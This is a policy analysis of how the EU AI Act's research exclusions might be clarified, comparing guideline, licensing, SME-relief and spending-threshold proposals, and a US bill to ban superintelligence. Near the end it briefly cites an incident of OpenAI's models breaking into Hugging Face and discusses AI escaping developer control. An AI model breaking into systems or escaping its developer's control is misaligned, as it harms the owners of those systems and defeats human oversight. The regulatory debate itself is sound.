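On 4 December 2025 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would write guidelines on the AI Act during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets, on subjects such as classifying high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents. The research exclusions are not on the list, but in a separate paragraph the Commission acknowledges that stakeholders want clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8),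 especially for pre-clinical research and for developing medicines and medical devices. It promises to make this "a priority" but gives no date.

In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of draft guidelines on the research exclusions. The Commission had released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May, after several delays (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and guidelines on transparency in July (RAPS, *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*). Both affect far more companies than the research exclusions do, which may explain why they came first.

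Suppose a drug company builds software for pre-clinical research, the work done on a medicine before it is tested on people. The software predicts which compounds will damage the liver, and the company uses it to decide which ones to study further. Article 2(8) no longer covers the software because it is finished and in use. Article 2(6) covers it only if choosing compounds counts as purely scientific research, even though the company hopes to sell a drug. Recital 25 does not settle this, because it discusses research aimed at an AI product, and the product here is a medicine. The guidelines could settle it, but the company would probably have few duties either way, because its software is not a medical device and is not on the list of sensitive uses.

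Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* describes existing guidance from the EU's medical-device and AI boards. Under that guidance, most higher-risk devices that contain AI are automatically high-risk under the AI Act, while the simplest devices and those made in-house are not. A hospital that builds its own lung-cancer system and uses it on its own patients cannot claim the scientific exclusion, but it may still avoid the high-risk duties because it made the system in-house. A company that sells the same system to hospitals cannot rely on that exception.

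The silent test of stroke software is the case that most needs an official answer. The Commission could state whether a test counts as real-world testing when no doctor sees the results, and whether the patients whose scans it uses must consent. Hospitals would then know before starting a test which procedure to follow.

One weakness of the plan is its focus on medicine. A computer science department could not use guidance on stroke software to decide whether it may upload a language model. Wernick and Meding point out that in its Omnibus proposal the Commission recognised the need for guidance on both exclusions, but that medical research made it urgent. Guidelines also cannot override the Act's wording or bind the courts. But they are much quicker than legislation, and lawmakers left both exclusions unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

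### Making room for publication

Wernick and Meding want the EU either to revise the Act or to issue an authoritative interpretation. They ask the Commission to confirm four things:

- how an AI model differs from an AI system
- when academic publishing triggers the Act's duties
- whether disclaimers, contracts and licences that limit a release to scientific research are valid
- how the research exclusions apply to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

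The legal scholar Michèle Finck also wants clearer guidance on how to interpret the exemptions, according to the University of Tübingen's *New Publication on the AI Act's Research Exemption*. She argues that they are ambiguous and hard to apply, and that guidance should support innovation while keeping researchers accountable.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, makes the more specific proposal that Article 2(6) explicitly cover publishing a model or system "for purely research purposes". It calls the present position a "publishing paradox" because conferences encourage researchers to share models, but sharing may bring them under the Act.

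This would protect a doctoral student who uploads a model with a paper and does nothing further with it. It would probably also protect Marin's largest Delphi model, which its developers trained as an experiment. It would not help the Swiss universities behind Apertus, because they want businesses to use their model.

The study included 15 stakeholder interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, but its section on research exemptions cites only legal scholarship, including work by Wernick and Meding and by Finck. The proposal therefore adds support for the legal argument but no new evidence that researchers are withholding models.

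Hacker and colleagues describe their change as a clarification, but it would probably require an amendment. Article 2(6) mentions only putting AI into service, while uploading a model may count as placing it on the market. The Act does not mention academic publication, so guidelines that added it to the article would be easy to challenge. The Commission has more freedom to interpret "commercial activity", which the Act does not define. It could explain that an occasional, unsupported upload by a university is not commercial, which would solve much of the same problem without amending Article 2(6).

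### What happens after the download

The strongest objection to exempting publication is that researchers cannot control what happens to a model once it is public. A model released for research can be in a commercial product the next day. If the researcher is exempt, someone else has to take on the duties, or the product will be built on a model that nobody has documented.

For high-risk systems, Wernick and Meding offer a partial answer based on intended purpose. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. If someone else later gives it a high-risk purpose, they become the provider. Researchers could therefore label their work a "pre-compliant research publication".

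Suppose a university releases exam-marking software clearly labelled as only for studying bias against second-language writers. A school downloads it and marks real exams. On this argument, the school takes on the provider's duties, including documenting how the university trained the software. Few schools could do that, so a careful school would not use the software, but a careless one might still use it despite the label.

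Wernick and Meding accept that the argument has limits. Providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a label will not protect someone who publishes an obviously dangerous system. A label may also not be enough for general-purpose models, because their providers' duties do not depend on a single intended purpose.

Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, if a developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. The Commission could treat research-only licences in the same way. A university would then be free to publish its model, and a company that ignored the licence would take on the provider's duties. The university could also sue the company for breach of the licence.

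Official recognition would also make it safer for a university to choose a research-only licence, which costs it the open-source exemption.

The remaining danger is that a company pays a university to train and publish a model, then uses it under a separate commercial licence. Wernick and Meding insist that any accommodation for academics must not let commercial actors avoid a provider's duties, though they do not explain how to prevent this. One possible rule would withdraw the protection whenever a funder of the model obtains commercial rights to it, but this would also affect many ordinary industry grants.

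### Treating universities like small firms

Wernick and Meding also propose that researchers whom the Act does cover should get the privileges that small firms have under three of its articles. These include simplified technical documentation, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (normally free), and lower fees for having a product assessed.

The list omits what may be the most valuable concession, a lower cap on fines for small firms. The maximum fine for most companies is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms face the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while a university could be fined up to €15 million if its country allows fines on public bodies.

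According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendments extended simplified documentation and certain other exemptions to small mid-caps, companies just too big to count as small or medium-sized. The amendments did not extend the same relief to universities.

An opponent could reply that a university with 20,000 employees and its own legal department is not small, but the group doing the work often is. It may be a professor and three students on a grant. A limit based on the project's budget would separate such groups from a national laboratory. The relief would still be modest, because a group whose only product is a paper would have to keep even simplified documentation up to date after the grant had run out.

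### Definitions and disclosure

Meszaros and colleagues want the EU to define "scientific research" and "real-world conditions". They propose criteria for each exclusion and a process for deciding when a system has moved from research into real use. They also want practical guidelines, revised regularly because the technology changes quickly.

Clearer rules could sometimes be stricter. Meszaros and colleagues lean towards treating silent tests as real-world testing when the system is meant for diagnosis. If the Commission agreed, hospitals that now regard such tests as ordinary development would need an approved plan and patients' consent. Some would probably stop running them. The stricter rules may be justified to protect patients, but silent tests are a cheap and fairly safe way to find errors before a doctor relies on the software.

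The proposed process for deciding when research ends could have its largest effect outside medicine, by settling when an AI company's internal model leaves the development phase. The other European proposals would help little with this question because they concern academics who publish their work, which the company does not. A test based on what employees do with the model would be more useful than a fixed limit on the number of users, because a company could stay just below the limit.

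Meszaros and colleagues also suggest transparency requirements for research with private partners. For example, a hospital that studied scans with a company's funding might have to publish the company's name and the company's rights to the results. If the company launched a diagnostic product a year later, an authority could begin an inquiry with these disclosures.

The Act does not apply to excluded research, so it cannot order excluded researchers to disclose anything. Lawmakers would have to make disclosure a condition of the exclusion. Honest partnerships would then do most of the paperwork, since an organisation that hides its commercial aims may also fail to mention its partners. But that organisation would lose the exclusion if anyone discovered the omission, and an authority can prove a missing declaration far more easily than a hidden motive.

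Members of the European Parliament are already arguing over a definition of research in the GDPR negotiations. Wyber reports that some want to delete the proposed definition because it would be a basis for lighter data protection duties. He replies that regulators and courts would then have to decide case by case what counts as research, which is what researchers complain about now. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wants to define research by its "purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", regardless of who carries it out, so a corporate laboratory that published its findings could qualify.

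Other amendments would exclude the development or training of AI from the definition of scientific research. Wyber sees a tension with the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe, part of a science recruitment package worth nearly €1 billion. If courts applied that definition to Article 2(6) of the AI Act, the exclusion might protect a biologist who builds AI to study cells, but not a computer scientist who builds it to study AI.

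### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI laws should apply to the largest developers rather than to particular models. They argue that training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities, and that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. A law could identify these companies by how much they spend on AI research and development.

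California's revenue threshold moves in this direction, but it applies only to developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A test based only on spending would classify developers quite differently. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion a year.

| Developer | California's test | Spending test |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on AI, has a frontier model and sells nothing | Basic duties | Full duties |
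| Private university with a large hospital that spends $200 million on one frontier model | Probably full duties | None |
| Retailer with $10 billion in sales that spends $60 million on one frontier model | Full duties | None |
| Software company that spends $2 billion a year on many small models | None | Full duties |

The first two results are clear improvements. The laboratory without revenue could not avoid the main duties, and a university would not acquire them just because its hospital was busy. Even the Allen Institute for AI's entire $152 million programme to build open models for scientists is far below the assumed threshold.

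The approach also avoids several of the EU's hardest questions, such as whether a company has placed an internal model on the market or whether an automated AI researcher does science. The company has duties because of its size, and lawmakers can apply them to everything it builds. A research exemption for large companies would make little sense, because developers come under the law based on their research spending.

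The last row shows the main way a spending threshold could cover too much. A company could spend heavily on fraud detection or recommendations without building anything that could help someone make a weapon. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring that the company develop a frontier model. In California, that would mean keeping the compute threshold and replacing the revenue threshold with a spending threshold. The state's technology department could recommend something close to this, since it is already reviewing whether the higher tier should cover "well-resourced" developers.

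A more serious objection is that dangerous models can come from small organisations. A spin-out that receives a university's frontier model, or a team that trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might spend very little. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies. This is a reasonable assumption for now, given the cost of frontier training, but the same abilities become cheaper to reproduce each year. A law could impose basic duties on anyone with a sufficiently capable model and reserve the rest for large developers, but someone would then have to test small developers' models, including those from universities.

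Spending is also easier to manipulate than revenue. A company that wants to hide research spending can book an engineer's salary as product maintenance or rent chips through a partner. Auditors deal with similar problems when companies claim research tax credits, though those companies have a reason to exaggerate their research spending.

### Banning some systems before anyone builds them

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November 2026 that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

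The case for such a ban is almost the reverse of the case for Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes development before release because an unreleased product usually reaches hardly anyone. If a system could escape its developer's control, the danger would begin in the laboratory, and a law that applied only after release would come too late. The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face makes this harder to dismiss as speculation.

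Reason objected in the title of its article that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". Any ban based on traits is open to this objection, because most traits come in degrees. A ban on systems that could speed up AI research, for instance, could cover the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers already use. A supporter could answer that a ban on precursors has to come close to existing systems, since its purpose is to stop development before the last step. That position is coherent, but the bill's supporters then have to defend giving up some useful AI as well as preventing a hypothetical kind.

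Traits also do not depend on a developer's budget, so a ban based on them alone could apply to a university's small model, which every compute threshold in American law leaves out.

The boundary would be especially difficult to draw for safety research. A strict ban on traits such as deception could make it illegal to build the deliberately flawed models that safety researchers study. But a broad exception for safety research would give every frontier developer a reason to describe its work that way, often truthfully, because these companies study the safety of the models they intend to sell. A university exemption like New York's would be easier to police, but it would leave out the company researchers who have access to the most capable models. Permission for individual experiments, as with research on dangerous pathogens, would be more precise, but it would require a regulator with enough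 experts to judge each application.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The ban would not affect most existing products, but it would apply directly to the automated AI researchers that large companies want to build. It would still need a threshold, because otherwise it would also cover a doctoral student who asks a coding agent to improve the training of a small model.
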